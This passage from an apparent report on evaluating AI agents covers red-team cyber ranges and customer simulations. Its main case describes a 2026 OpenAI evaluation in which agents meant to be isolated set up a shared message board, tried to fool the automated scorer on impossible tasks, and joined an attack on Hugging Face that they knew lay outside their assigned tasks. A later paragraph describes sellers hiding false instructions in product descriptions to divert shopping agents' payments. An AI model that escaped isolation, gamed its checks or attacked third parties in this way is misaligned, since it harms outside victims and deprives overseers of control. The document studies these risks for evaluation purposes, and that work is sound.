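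Even defenses that follow fixed rules make a large difference. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether agents that had already broken into a system could keep their access, running the same 128 tasks with the system's built-in security controls off and on. Turning the controls on cut the agents' success rate by 13 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. The agents mostly treated a blocked command as an ordinary error and retried it with small changes.

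A range without defenders therefore overstates how often an attack would succeed on a defended network. The difference remains with more recent models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every network-attack challenge in the evaluation, but that the abilities it showed did not extend to fully hardened targets.

For a decision about whether to release a model, overstating its abilities is a more cautious error than understating them. However, AISI expects that ranges without defenses will soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart. A simplified network can also understate a model's abilities, for instance by having no employees for the attacker to deceive.

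### Agents that were meant to work alone

Testing each agent alone leaves out anything that agents could do together. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit known software weaknesses. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and meant to be isolated from the rest. Some of them found a way to communicate, and many then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

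OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents used a shared message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes the test's developers had not noticed. They looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. They divided the work, and one agent coordinated it by handing out hundreds of assignments. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. After one agent found a way in and another repeated it, hundreds dropped other projects to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board at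 that time took part, although they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

A single agent could not have done some of what the group did. For example, agents with little time left on their own tasks ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, so that the others could learn from the results. METR also believes that the group reached several technical milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

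METR is cautious about how much the agents' cooperation achieved. By July 13 the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them. The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis, even though such agents are often unreliable. This was also a single incident with a large share of impossible tasks, so it cannot show how often agents would cooperate like this elsewhere.

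Tests of lone agents can miss such behavior because sharing can spread a rare discovery to every agent. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovering a useful fact. Among 700 isolated agents, 0.7 will know it on average. There is about a 50% chance that at least one of the 700 discovers it, and if the agents share what they find, all of them will then know it. Sharing therefore raises the average to about 350, although no individual agent has become more capable.

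Sharing also undermines the 3/n rule, which assumes that runs are independent. When agents can influence each other, a thousand runs may behave more like one large run.

### What would a likely failure be?

Researchers have no accepted disturbance model for customers, sellers or other agents, so the most likely failure is poorly defined. Traffic researchers disagree about details, but they can measure how often drivers brake hard on a particular kind of road. How often customers lose their temper depends on who they are, what they are buying and how the agent has treated them so far.

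The measured failure rate also depends on which customers the test includes. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The overall failure rate would be 50.5% if one customer in ten belonged to the second group, and 55% if half did.

A language model that plays the customer assigns a probability to every word it writes, and a tester could in principle use these probabilities as the disturbance model for adaptive stress testing. But they describe the model's behavior, and people may behave very differently. For example, a solver using GPT-4o's probabilities would treat five short customer messages in a row as practically impossible, although this is an everyday occurrence with people. If each message is short independently of the others, Zhou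 and colleagues' figures give the sequence a probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for GPT-4o and 0.29⁵, or about one in 500, for people.

Another difficulty is that a customer can word the same complaint in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability. As with the bystander who splits every collision into many versions, the probability of the most likely failing conversation is a poor measure of how often the agent fails. The tester would first have to decide which conversations count as the same.

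The comparison with traffic is weakest when the other party is an opponent. Unlike pedestrians, attackers study their targets for weaknesses, and a dishonest seller may do this with shopping agents. In the Microsoft market, some businesses put false instructions into their descriptions to make agents buy from them, and with several models this often diverted all the payments. The past frequency of such tricks is a poor guide to their future frequency, because people use them more once they work. For opponents, it may make more sense to look for the worst they could do within a given budget than for what they are most likely to do.

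The experiments with customers, markets and defenders compare settings that the researchers chose in advance. Zhou, Bansal, Mayoral-Vilches and their colleagues do not use a solver to search for likely failures or importance sampling to estimate their probability, so their results do not show how well those methods would work on language-model agents.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents on many tasks with simulated customers, then using real people as the customers in a smaller set that covers every domain and both easy and hard tasks. They suggest checking whether the agents still rank in the same order. This is the closest parallel to methods that use a fast simulator to guide a slower one. It would help a company choose between two agents, but it would not show how often either one fails, since both could fail twice as often with people and keep the same ranking.
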